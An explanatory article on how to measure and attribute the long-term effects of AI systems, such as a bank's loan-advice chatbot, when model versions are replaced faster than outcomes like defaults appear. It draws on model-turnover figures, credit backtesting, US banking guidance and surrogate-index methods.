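# Evaluating the long-term effects of AI systems that are replaced before those effects appear

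## Effects that arrive after the system has been replaced

Companies replace their AI systems every few weeks or months, but many of the systems' effects on people take a year or longer to appear. By the time a loan goes bad, or a trainee turns out never to have learned a skill, the software that contributed is no longer in use. Long-term evaluation of AI systems is the attempt to measure and predict such effects, and to determine who is responsible for them, after the system has been replaced. It draws on credit risk, medical statistics, reinforcement learning and liability law, where similar problems arose earlier.

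Suppose a bank's chatbot, which runs on a model rented from an AI developer, advises a borrower in March to take $18,000 over five years instead of $12,000 over three. The bank moves the chatbot to a newer model in May and again in September. The following March, the borrower stops paying. The bank wants to know whether the advice contributed, but the system that gave it has been out of use for ten months.

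A *version* is one fixed configuration of a deployed AI system, consisting of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the instructions, tools, memory and safeguards around them. If the bank rewrites the instructions but keeps the model, it has a new version. An *alias* is a product or model name that stays the same while the version behind it changes. Here the alias is "the bank's assistant", which the borrower dealt with throughout. *Service life* is how long a version handles real use, which is two months in this case. *Outcome delay* is the time between a system's action and when someone can observe its effect, which is twelve months in this case.

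Aliases can confuse professionals too. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, whose dated name refers to one fixed model. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after that, and which model it would then refer to. Other aliases are designed to switch between models over time, such as one ending in "latest" that appears in OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026. If a bank records only an alias, it may be unable to work out a year later which model advised whom.

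Evaluation becomes much harder when a system's effects take longer to appear than the system stays in service. Suppose a version gives advice at a steady rate for *L* weeks, and each piece of advice shows its effect *D* weeks later. Advice from week *t* shows its effect in week *t* + *D*, so the version is still running then only if *t* + *D* is no more than *L*. This is true for a share 1 − *D*/*L* of the advice, and for none of it once *D* reaches *L*. If a version runs for nine weeks and customers complain about a mistake within three weeks, engineers learn of two thirds of the cases while they can still correct that version. A default after 52 weeks always comes too late to correct the version that gave the advice.

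The same problem arises with much shorter delays than those in lending. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) point out in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* that an AI teaching tool may be obsolete within a semester, before anyone has gathered evidence on whether students learn from it. They say calculators changed roughly every ten years, which gave schools time to adapt.

### How fast versions turn over

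The most recent figures on turnover come from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Its AI Gateway passes requests from those applications to models from many developers, so Vercel can see which models its customers use and when they switch. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old.

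Cawley's headline gives a six-week half-life of usage without defining the term. It could mean that a model's traffic falls by half in the six weeks after its peak, or that half of all traffic on a given day goes to models no more than six weeks old. The companion figure fits both meanings. If the median age is six weeks, most traffic must go to models under two months old. If instead each model's traffic halves every six weeks, and developers release similarly popular models at a steady pace, models younger than two months (8.7 weeks) receive 1 − 0.5^(8.7/6), or 63%, of traffic.

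Reading the half-life as the decline of a single model, one can ask how much of its traffic is left when a one-year outcome comes in. Assume that the decline is exponential, meaning that the model loses the same fraction of its remaining traffic in every equal stretch of time. A year contains 52/6, or about 8.67, half-lives:

0.5^(52/6) ≈ 1/406 ≈ 0.25%

If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, 22% of it remains after three months, 5% after six months, and one part in 406 after 52 weeks, or eight and two-thirds halvings. A company that learned at week 52 that the model had been giving harmful advice, and withdrew it that day, would therefore protect about one user for every 400 the model had at its peak. The rest would already have moved to other models, and the year-old outcomes give no direct evidence about those models.

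This result depends heavily on the assumption of exponential decline, which probably overstates how fast some models disappear. In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts the share of customers that a model still has in its fifth month between high single digits and about 40%. A six-week half-life implies 8% at five months, which matches the bottom of that range. A model that kept 40% and went on declining at the same rate would still have 11% after a year, about 45 times the 0.25% implied by a six-week half-life. The comparison is rough because it uses customers rather than traffic, and someone who sends a hundredth of their former requests is still a customer, but it suggests that 0.25% applies to the models that disappear fastest.

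Teams switch models quickly because they only have to change a setting. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* of May 2026, which draws on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, even though the older Sonnet models were still available. Customers switch between developers just as readily. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek carried under 1% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments in which the industry measures text) in April, and by July only Anthropic's carried more, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. This makes it harder to apply old evidence to a new system, since the replacement may come from a different company and have little in common with what it replaced.

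All this describes one unusual platform, whose users are developers who chose a gateway that makes switching models easy. A hospital or lender that must test a model before relying on it presumably switches more slowly. Even on commercial platforms, some old models remain in use. Databricks, a data company whose own gateway serves thousands of enterprises, still listed GPT-5 Nano by name among the OpenAI models in use at the start of November 2026, several generations after its release. On the other hand, Vercel counts only models. A bank can change its instructions or safeguards every week without changing the model, so versions in the full sense turn over faster than such figures show.

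Official availability lasts much longer than heavy use. Customers can still use a model that OpenAI has deprecated until its announced shutdown date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice of 11 June 2026 that older GPT-5 and o3 models would leave its API six months later. By then the original GPT-5, released in August 2025, will have been available for sixteen months. Suppose a bank used it at a steady rate from the first day to the last. By the formula above, the bank would see one-year outcomes before the shutdown for only a quarter of its customers, those it advised in the first four months. Meanwhile, OpenAI keeps releasing new models. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public list of release dates, puts GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November.

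### What it means for a version to cause a default

Even with perfect records of which version advised the borrower, the bank does not know whether the advice caused the default. The causal effect of the advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same borrower in the same year with different advice or none. Nobody can observe both outcomes.

A randomised trial can estimate the assistant's effect on a group of borrowers. The bank randomly gives the assistant to half of 20,000 applicants and the old leaflet to the rest, then waits a year. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike apart from small chance differences. If 600 of those with the assistant default and 500 of the others do, the assistant added about 100 defaults on balance. The trial cannot show which of the 600 borrowers defaulted because of the assistant.

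Without the lottery, the comparison is subject to confounding, where something else affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. For example, people already short of money may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help. Comparing successive versions adds another confounder, because people use them at different times. If borrowers who used the March version default more often than those who used the September version, the advice may have improved, but interest rates may also have fallen, or the bank may have tightened its lending rules over the summer.

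*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates the point with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logged every case in which a clinician overrode it, and kept the records for outside checking. The other let clinicians use it where they found it helpful. Both know how often the model is right, but only the first can work out what it changed for patients. Srivastava and Sah judge that most organisations resemble the second hospital, and that by the time somebody asks what a system did, the data needed to answer are permanently lost. A short service life leaves less time to collect those data. The bank, for example, could randomise use of the March version only in March and April.

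Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when observation stops, or the data are analyzed, before the outcome has had its full time to occur. A three-month-old loan in good standing may still default in month ten, so lenders wait for a fixed period, often a year or more, before they count a loan as good.

Censoring makes newer versions look better than older ones. For example, 6% of borrowers might default within a year under both the first and the latest version of a bank's lending system. Once the first version's borrowers have completed their year, the bank sees a 6% default rate. The latest version's borrowers took out their loans three months ago, and only 1% have defaulted so far, so the new version looks six times safer. The same would happen with every new version the bank released. A fair comparison measures both groups a year after they borrowed, which means waiting nine more months,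 and by then the bank will have replaced the latest version too.

### Past harm, future harm and responsibility

When the loan goes bad, people at the bank are likely to treat three separate questions as one: what the old version caused, what the current version will cause, and who is accountable for the harm.

Upgrading the system does not change what the old version caused. To find that out, the bank needs a record of which version gave what advice to whom, and a comparison group from the same months. Outcomes from the old version help predict the current version's effects only to the extent that the two behave alike in whatever way caused the harm, and someone has to give reasons to think they do. Who is responsible for the harm is a question of law and fairness. The bank can still be responsible after it replaces the system, and a court may be able to decide this with little knowledge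 of how the system caused the harm.

The two versions can easily differ in whether they harm customers. The March version may have pushed people into default while the September version does not, because the developer corrected the fault in between. The bank would then need to compensate customers but could keep using the current version. Alternatively, the March version may have been harmless and an upgrade may have introduced the fault. In that case, anyone relying on the clean record from the spring would wrongly conclude that the September version is safe.

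"We have replaced that model" is at best a partial answer to questions about the current version, but developers also tend to give it when asked what the earlier model did and what they owe the people affected. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to several suicides, and in the next sentence credits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with openness about fixing the models. A fix may well protect later users, but it does not change what the earlier model did to the people in the lawsuits or what OpenAI owes their families.

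### Six approaches and where they divide

Lenders track all the loans made in one period until the outcomes are known, even if the model that helped to make them has been replaced. Analysts who cannot wait that long predict the late outcome from an early measure that tends to go with it, such as a missed first payment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, have methods for dividing the credit for a late result among the many actions that came before it. With good records of one version and stated assumptions about how its successor differs, an analyst can also estimate what effects the successor would have had. Developers can test a system over months of simulated time with simulated users before they release it. Courts and regulators can hold the organisation responsible, since the bank and the developer usually still exist after the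 version has been replaced.

Much of the disagreement among these approaches is about how long a finding about a model stays true of its successors. If it stays true for only a few weeks, a lender that waits for outcomes learns hardly anything about its current model, and evidence about earlier models can't be used to judge later ones. Published research has the same weakness, and Axios notes that much of it is out of date when it appears.

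The approaches also differ in how much researchers must be able to learn about lasting effects by watching people for several weeks. Prediction from early signals works only if those weeks are informative. The same is true of simulation, because developers have to check their simulated users against real ones and only have time to do so over a short period.

The remaining dispute is over what happens when several versions of a system have affected the same person. The borrower may have asked about the loan in March, a late payment in June and refinancing in October, and received answers from three different systems with the same name. If nobody can separate the effects of those answers, it will be very hard to attribute the default to a single piece of advice. A rule that holds the bank responsible for the whole sequence would not require that attribution.

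## Waiting for outcomes, as lenders do with credit models

A lender's scorecard is a model that uses facts about an applicant to estimate their chance of default. If it estimates a 3% risk, nobody can check that estimate for a year or more. Lenders still wait and check it, even if they have stopped using the scorecard in the meantime.

Lenders have good reasons to wait. A bank wants to know whether a customer repaid, and every quicker method uses a substitute, such as a missed first payment or a simulated borrower. The bank needs real outcomes to check that the substitute is correlated with repayment. The old version's customers are also still paying off their loans, and the bank needs to know what losses to expect from them and whether it owes any of them compensation. Waiting takes little extra work, because the bank already records repayments and only has to keep the predictions and a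 record of which version handled each customer.

### A backtest step by step

A *backtest* compares a model's past predictions with what later happened. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the main US text on checking bank models until April 2026, sets two conditions. The cases must come from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, since a model can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it. The observation period must also be as long as the forecast period, so testing a twelve-month prediction requires twelve months of repayment data.

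The lender first defines default. Under Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, a borrower defaults when they fall 90 days behind on payments, and the lender watches for this over a twelve-month *performance window*. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide mainly for small and medium-sized British lenders such as credit unions, gives 12 to 18 months as the usual window for models that score new applications.

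Next the lender groups the loans by *vintage*, meaning all the loans it made in the same period, and follows each group as it ages. Here are invented figures for the bank whose chatbot changed model in May and September, as they would stand the following March:

| Loans made in | Chatbot version | In default within 6 months | Within 9 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | first | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
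| June | second | 1.3% | 2.8% | not yet known |
| September | third | 0.9% | not yet known | not yet known |

Reading down a column compares the vintages at the same age, which avoids the censoring problem. At nine months, the June loans were doing worse than the March loans had been, at 2.8% against 2.1%, although June's latest figure is lower than March's latest figure of 3.4%.

When a vintage has completed its window, the lender adds up the predicted chances of default to get an expected number. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance each, it predicted 30 defaults. Suppose 42 of them default. Even a perfectly accurate model would rarely hit 30 exactly, so the lender needs to know how far chance alone could push the count. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

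√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4

The excess of 12 defaults is therefore 12/5.4, or 2.2, standard deviations. If the model were accurate, about one vintage in fifty would have 42 or more defaults, so the lender should suspect that the model predicts too few.

Lenders usually decide in advance how large a gap will prompt an investigation. Fair4All Finance suggests a 90% confidence interval, which here runs from about 21 to 39 defaults, so 42 falls outside it. A worked example in the guide instead sets the limits at 10% above and below the prediction. For this vintage the limits would be 27 and 33 defaults, and even if the model were accurate, defaults would fall outside them about half the time. With 100,000 loans, a 10% gap would be more than five standard deviations and would almost certainly not be due to chance.

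Small vintages also make real faults harder to detect. If the true default rate were 4% instead of the predicted 3%, the number of defaults would still fall inside the 90% interval about four times in ten. Short service lives make this worse, because each version handles fewer loans before the lender replaces it. A lender can pool loans from several months, as Fair4All Finance advises for low volumes, but the pooled group may contain loans from several versions.

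The assumption that borrowers default independently is often wrong. In a recession, many people lose their jobs and default at the same time. Suppose the economy moves the true default rate up or down from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. For 1,000 loans, that is 5 defaults, which adds 5² = 25 to the variance of 29.1 from individual chance and raises the standard deviation from 5.4 to about 7.4. The 42 defaults are then only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, just inside the 90% interval. Adding more loans from the same year won't help much, because the same economy affects them all.

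A model that predicts too few defaults may still rank borrowers well. If the borrowers it scored as riskiest defaulted most often, the lender can keep the ranking and raise all the estimates, which is much less work than building a new model. Fair4All Finance therefore checks ranking and accuracy separately. It measures ranking with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ordering and 100% for a perfect one. It suggests that a lender might investigate if the coefficient falls by a tenth of its original value.

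### What a short window misses

FICO's *Can Focusing on Basel II Increase Your Bank’s Bad Debt?* describes one bank's unsecured loans, of which 2.5% had gone bad after 12 months, 4.5% after 18 and 5.5% after 24. The bank had trained its model on 12-month outcomes, so it had counted the borrowers whose loans went bad in the second year, 30 in every 1,000, as good customers. FICO estimates that this mistake cost one bank around €5 million a year in extra bad debt.

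This example comes from FICO, which sells credit-scoring products, and the post names neither the bank nor the number of loans. The percentages show that a 12-month window can miss more than half of the defaults, but not how much worse it makes lending decisions. If people who default in their second year resemble those who default in their first, a model built on first-year defaults will still rank borrowers correctly, and the lender can raise its estimates of defaults. The short window harms lending decisions when late defaulters are a different sort of borrower from early ones.

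An AI adviser could easily cause a different kind of late default. Before interest, the five-year loan that the chatbot recommended costs $300 a month and the three-year loan $333, so the advice makes the first year slightly easier. It also leaves the borrower in debt for two more years, during which a job loss could lead to default. A backtest that stopped at twelve months might show that the advice had reduced defaults. To find out whether it reduced them over the whole loan, the bank would have to follow the March borrowers for five years.

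Lenders can report an early result at 12 months and revise it into a complete one at 24 months, provided they have kept the records and someone is still responsible for reviewing them.

### What a lender can check before the loans mature

Lenders use several checks while they wait. The most common, the *population stability index* (PSI), measures how much the mix of scores has changed since developers built the model. The lender sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's share in the development data, *d*, with its share among recent applicants, *o*. The index adds up one term for every band:

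PSI = Σ (*o* − *d*) × ln(*o*/*d*)

Suppose 20% of applicants had low scores in the development data, 50% had medium scores and 30% had high scores, and the shares are now 40%, 40% and 20%. The terms are 0.139, 0.022 and 0.041, which add up to 0.20. By the industry's rule of thumb, 0.10 marks a moderate shift and 0.25 a severe one.

The lender can calculate this on the day the applications arrive because the formula doesn't use outcomes, but that also means the result can't show whether anyone will repay. Fair4All Finance points out that a large shift may be harmless, for instance if the lender has launched a new product and the model works well for the customers it attracts. Conversely, if rents rise sharply, default rates can double while applicants' scores stay the same.

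A bank could use the same index on its chatbot's recommendations. If the March version recommended five-year loans to 20% of customers and the May version recommends them to 40%, the bank will see within days that the advice has changed, but it won't yet know whether the advice is worse. Lenders also count early signs of trouble, such as two missed payments in six months. These are closer to an outcome, but they are still a surrogate for default, which raises other questions.

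Lenders can also run a *challenger*, a candidate replacement, beside the model in use. Both models score every applicant, but only the current model's scores affect decisions. A year later the lender compares both sets of predictions with the same outcomes. If the current model predicted 30 defaults, the challenger predicted 40, and 42 borrowers defaulted, the challenger's prediction was closer. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, recommended this comparison in their joint guidance, OCC (2011). They wrote that if an adjusted version of a model did no better than the original, developers should expect to change it further before it replaces the original.

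Following the comparison literally would delay each replacement by a year, and few banks would accept that for a system whose developer releases a new model every couple of months. A lender can avoid this delay by testing the challenger on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Development and validation of credit scoring models*, tested credit-card scoring models on other borrowers from the same period and on borrowers from a later one. Testing on later borrowers is more realistic, since a lender always uses a model on people who apply after its developers have finished. But the training text of a language model from 2026 probably includes information about the economy of 2025, so the model may do better on loans from 2025 than on loans whose outcomes are still unknown.

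None of this works when the bank's chatbot gives advice. Two scorecards can make predictions about the same borrower without affecting what the borrower does, but advice is meant to change that, so rerunning old cases can't test the advice.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Lenders have a similar gap in their data, because they learn whether the people they lent to repaid but not whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decisions under study also determine which cases have a known outcome.

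Suppose a model scores 1,300 applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 3% chance of default, and the bank lends to them. It gives the other 300 a 15% chance, and the bank refuses them. If 30 of the 1,000 default, the backtest is perfect. But if the 300 would also have defaulted at a rate of only 3%, the bank refused 291 people who would have repaid. The bank could not learn this from its own records, however long it waited.

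In one of Fair4All Finance's worked examples, the lender automatically declines everyone in the lowest score band, so it has no repayment record for that band. In the bands above, staff approve some borderline applicants after a closer look. The lender learns whether those applicants repay, but staff presumably chose them because something in their circumstances was reassuring, so their repayments are a poor guide to how everyone else in the band would repay.

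The remedy is to lend to a random sample of the rejected applicants. If the bank approved 60 of the 300, it would expect nine defaults at a rate of 15% and about two at a rate of 3%, a difference large enough to notice. The bank would risk losing money to get this information, since the 15% estimate may be right. It might also harm some of those 60 people by lending them money they can't repay.

Selective labels also make it harder to judge a new model on old cases. The most interesting cases are those where it disagrees with the old model, but the bank has no outcomes for people whom the old model refused and the new one would approve. A chatbot can create the same gap by talking customers out of borrowing. The bank sees no default, and can't tell whether the chatbot kept the customer out of trouble or put them off a loan that they would have repaid.

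The corresponding remedy for an adviser is a *holdback*, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version or gets no chatbot while everyone else gets the new one. If the advice is given once, the bank has to treat the two groups differently only while customers are choosing their loans. It can then retire the old version and keep following both groups. A holdback is harder to maintain when people use the system for months, as with a tutor or a companion, because the held-back group has to keep the old version throughout and the developer may shut it down first. A group that gets a printed leaflet instead of a chatbot doesn't depend on any developer, so the bank can maintain it for years.

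Holdbacks have to be large because defaults are rare. Suppose 5% of borrowers default with the leaflet and 6% with the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 8,100 borrowers in each group. Companies often prefer to hold back only a small share of customers. If the bank held back 5% of borrowers, it would need about 4,000 with the leaflet and 75,000 with the chatbot, and few banks arrange that many loans in the two months that a version is in use. A bank that kept its leaflet group for a year could collect enough borrowers, but it would be measuring the average effect of all the versions it had used that year. That average would help the bank decide whether to have a chatbot, but it wouldn't help much in choosing a version.

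### What US regulators ask of banks

In 2011 guidance usually called SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number, the OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote that banks should backtest models with long forecast horizons even though the data would take a long time to accumulate. In the meantime, banks should use "early warning" measures, starting very shortly after a model's introduction, and watch for trends. The regulators added that these measures were "not substitutes for back-testing", which banks should still carry out over the longer period. They also wanted banks to keep an inventory of models that included recently retired ones, and to check vendors' models against the bank's own outcomes. Together, these passages describe most of what a bank would need to judge a rented model after replacing it.

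On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with real events, and named backtesting as one form of it. They dropped the passage on long horizons from the discussion of validation. They describe keeping an inventory of models in development or in use as common practice, but do not mention retired ones. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

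A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the bank's scorecard but not its chatbot. This may change little for advice given in prose, because both texts define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which a chatbot recommending a five-year loan doesn't obviously do. The exclusion matters more if a bank uses a language model to estimate an applicant's probability of default. Under the regulators' 2011 definition, that system would have counted as a model, and the advice on long backtests would have applied to it.

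It is reasonable to doubt that last year's backtest describes this year's system when systems change rapidly. But rapid change is a weaker reason to leave such systems out of the guidance, because a bank knows least about the long-term effects of its newest systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the guidance, said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

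On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a 2026 executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence. It applies the framework mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and customer service. It creates no new duties, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

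*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what examiners may consider. Banks may adjust their performance measures and alarm thresholds to the consequences of a system's decisions, its autonomy and how fast it changes. They may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The amount and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. The OCC groups testing with documentation and auditability under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls keep working.

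More frequent testing suits systems that change quickly, but it doesn't make one-year outcomes arrive sooner. Detecting rare harms may also take more cases than one version ever handles. If a chatbot's advice seriously harms one customer in 10,000, a version that advises 5,000 people has a 61% chance of seriously harming none of them. The bank could replace that version and then the next one without seeing any serious harm from either, even though neither was safe. It would have to combine its records across versions to have much chance of detecting the problem.

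### Grading a model that nobody uses

A backtest finished this month measures how well last year's model performed, but the bank wants to know about the model it is using now. The old model's result alone isn't enough to judge the current one. However, it is also evidence about the people and methods that produced the old model, and they may well have produced the current one too.

Suppose a team has built five scorecards, and backtests found 1.3 to 1.5 times as many defaults as the scorecards predicted, or 1.4 times on average. The team's sixth scorecard predicts a default rate of 3%. The bank has no outcomes for it yet, but would be wise to plan for about 4.2%. If the five ratios had ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 with no pattern, the bank would have no correction to apply, but it would still know that this team's estimates are often wrong by a third or more and that it should leave a wide margin.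 Regulators accept a version of this reasoning. The OCC in 2011 and the Federal Reserve in 2026 both wrote that when a model depends on expert judgment, comparing its results with real outcomes helps to evaluate that judgment.

A bank that rents its model can grade itself in the same way, because it wrote the chatbot's instructions and decided that each version was fit for customers. If five versions passed the bank's tests before release, and holdbacks later showed that three of them had increased defaults, the bank's test is poor. That remains true whoever supplies the sixth version, as long as the bank keeps using the same test.

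The argument depends on enough staying the same between the old model and the new one, and often too little does. When a bank changes supplier, as many of Vercel's customers did within a few months in 2026, the former developer's record is no guide to the new one's. A team may have lost the people who did the work, or may have replaced a scorecard with a language model that fails in other ways. It may also have corrected a fault that the last backtest found, in which case the old record makes the new model look worse than it is.

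A short service life can also make a track record look longer than it is. A bank that used six versions in one year will have six backtests the year after, but nearly all the borrowers in them were repaying during the same months, at the same interest rates and in the same job market. Six good results may mean that the bank chooses its models well or that borrowers had a good year.

Past results are least useful when a new version can do something earlier versions could not. If the bank's next assistant fills in and submits the loan application itself, customers may borrow without reading the terms. The bank would have no results from earlier borrowers who took out loans that way.

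## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

If a bank waits a year to count defaults, it can measure a chatbot's effect accurately, but by then hardly anyone uses that version. If a version's traffic halves every six weeks, 71% of its use after the peak is still to come three weeks after the peak, so a rough prediction at that point can protect far more customers than an exact result a year later. The bank still has to choose a version for May. Without an estimate of the effect on defaults, it will choose by price, speed or customer ratings and hope that these correlate with repayment.

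Online platforms already use early signals to make decisions about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, but a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, so they extrapolate. Their methods come largely from medicine and economics, where researchers wanted to judge treatments before they could observe patients' survival or pupils' later employment.

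### Prentice's criterion

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. It isn't enough that the two go together in past data. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as

W ⟂ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the surrogate and X whatever researchers knew about each person beforehand. The condition means that among people with the same S and X, the treatment and the outcome are independent, so knowing who received the treatment doesn't help researchers predict the outcome.

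For the bank, S might be a borrower's payment record after three months. The bank would compare borrowers with the same income and the same record, to see whether those who used the chatbot later defaulted more often than those who read the leaflet. If they did, the chatbot caused harm that did not show up in the record. The five-year loan could easily cause such harm, because its smaller payments help borrowers early on but keep them in debt for longer, so payment records could improve while defaults rose.

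The criterion can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause of the early measure and the late outcome is enough to make it fail. For example, people with plenty of free time use an app more this month and are also more likely to be using it next year. Past data then exaggerate how much increasing this month's use will increase next year's.

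### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely meets Prentice's criterion, so Athey and colleagues combine many. Their method needs two datasets. One is historical and contains early measurements and late outcomes, but need not record any treatment. The other comes from a short experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements but ends before the late outcomes are known.

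The analyst first uses the historical data to predict the outcome from the early measurements. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], from the historical data

E stands for an average. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

effect = E[μ(S, X) | new version] − E[μ(S, X) | comparison group]

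For example, the bank's records might show that 30% of borrowers who missed a payment in their first three months defaulted within the year, against 2% of the others. In the experiment, 12% of the chatbot group and 8% of the leaflet group miss an early payment. The index predicts that 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 2% = 5.36% of the chatbot group will default, and 4.24% of the leaflet group. After three months, the bank can estimate that the chatbot raises the default rate by about 1.1 percentage points.

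This estimate is correct under three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be similar, which random assignment takes care of. The surrogates must meet Prentice's criterion. And the link between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the historical data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They point out that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. The two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold, because neither records both a person's treatment and their outcome.

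If the relationships are straight lines, the possible errors are easy to write down. Let the new version change the surrogate by ΔS, let the historical slope be *b* and the present slope *b′*, and let *d* be any effect that bypasses the surrogate. The index gives *b* × ΔS and the truth is *b′* × ΔS + *d*, so the truth differs from the estimate by

(*b′* − *b*) × ΔS + *d*

If the slope relating a surrogate to the late outcome changes, the resulting prediction error is larger for versions that move the surrogate further. The versions that move it most also look the most impressive in a short experiment.

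### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside county in the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers followed both groups' employment for nine years, or 36 quarters. Over that period the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

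To test whether they could have known the nine-year effect sooner, Athey and colleagues set aside the later results from Riverside. They estimated the relationship between early records and nine-year employment from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had joined the programme there. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records as surrogates, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect seen in those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded over time.

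Part of this success was automatic, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contributed about 30% of the total effect. Without them, the prediction for the remaining 30 quarters is about 5.0 points, still very close to the actual 5.3.

The index's estimate depended heavily on how many quarters of records it used, rising from 1.1 points with one quarter to 4.2 with three. Someone working in 1990 without the later results could not have known that one quarter was too few and six were enough. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later teams know how much early data they need.

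They also tested the assumptions against the full data and found that comparability did not hold. Employment in Riverside ended up about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The estimate may have held up anyway because a gap that is the same in both groups cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Without assuming comparability, the data are consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points, and without assuming Prentice's criterion, with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4. The precise estimate therefore depended on the assumptions, because the early records alone could not show whether the programme helped or harmed.

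Six quarters is also a long time for an AI company. It is a sixth of the nine-year period. For an outcome measured at one year, the same fraction would be two months, about as long as one of the bank's versions stays in use. But the effects of financial advice may not appear on the same relative schedule as those of job training.

### Two long experiments at WeChat

The original index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course, but a new app feature usually stays and keeps affecting people after the experiment is over. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the index to this case and tests it on WeChat, a Chinese social networking platform. The method estimates how users' behaviour in some weeks predicts their behaviour in the next, separately for users with and without the feature. It then predicts one week ahead, uses that prediction as data to predict the week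 after, and so on.

The first experiment ran for seven weeks and gave some of its 1.3 million users shortcuts to small apps they had recently opened. The second ran for 20 weeks and showed some of its 3.6 million users trending topics in the search box. Both measured how many days a week each user searched. The researchers used data from only the first few weeks to predict the results for the remaining weeks, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

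They compared the method with two alternatives. Constant extrapolation assumes that the average effect so far will continue. Vector autoregression, a standard forecasting tool in economics, forecasts several averages from their past values. In the table, bias is how far off the predictions were on average, and mean squared error (MSE) also increases when predictions scatter widely.

| Experiment and weeks used | Bias: surrogates | Bias: constant | Bias: autoregression | MSE: surrogates | MSE: constant | MSE: autoregression |
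|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2 weeks | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| First, 3 weeks | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.210 | 0.324 | 0.263 | 0.328 |
| First, 4 weeks | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.174 | 0.314 | 0.243 | 0.435 |
| Second, 8 weeks | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.520 |
| Second, 9 weeks | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.645 |
| Second, 10 weeks | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.565 | 0.201 | 0.096 | 2.552 |

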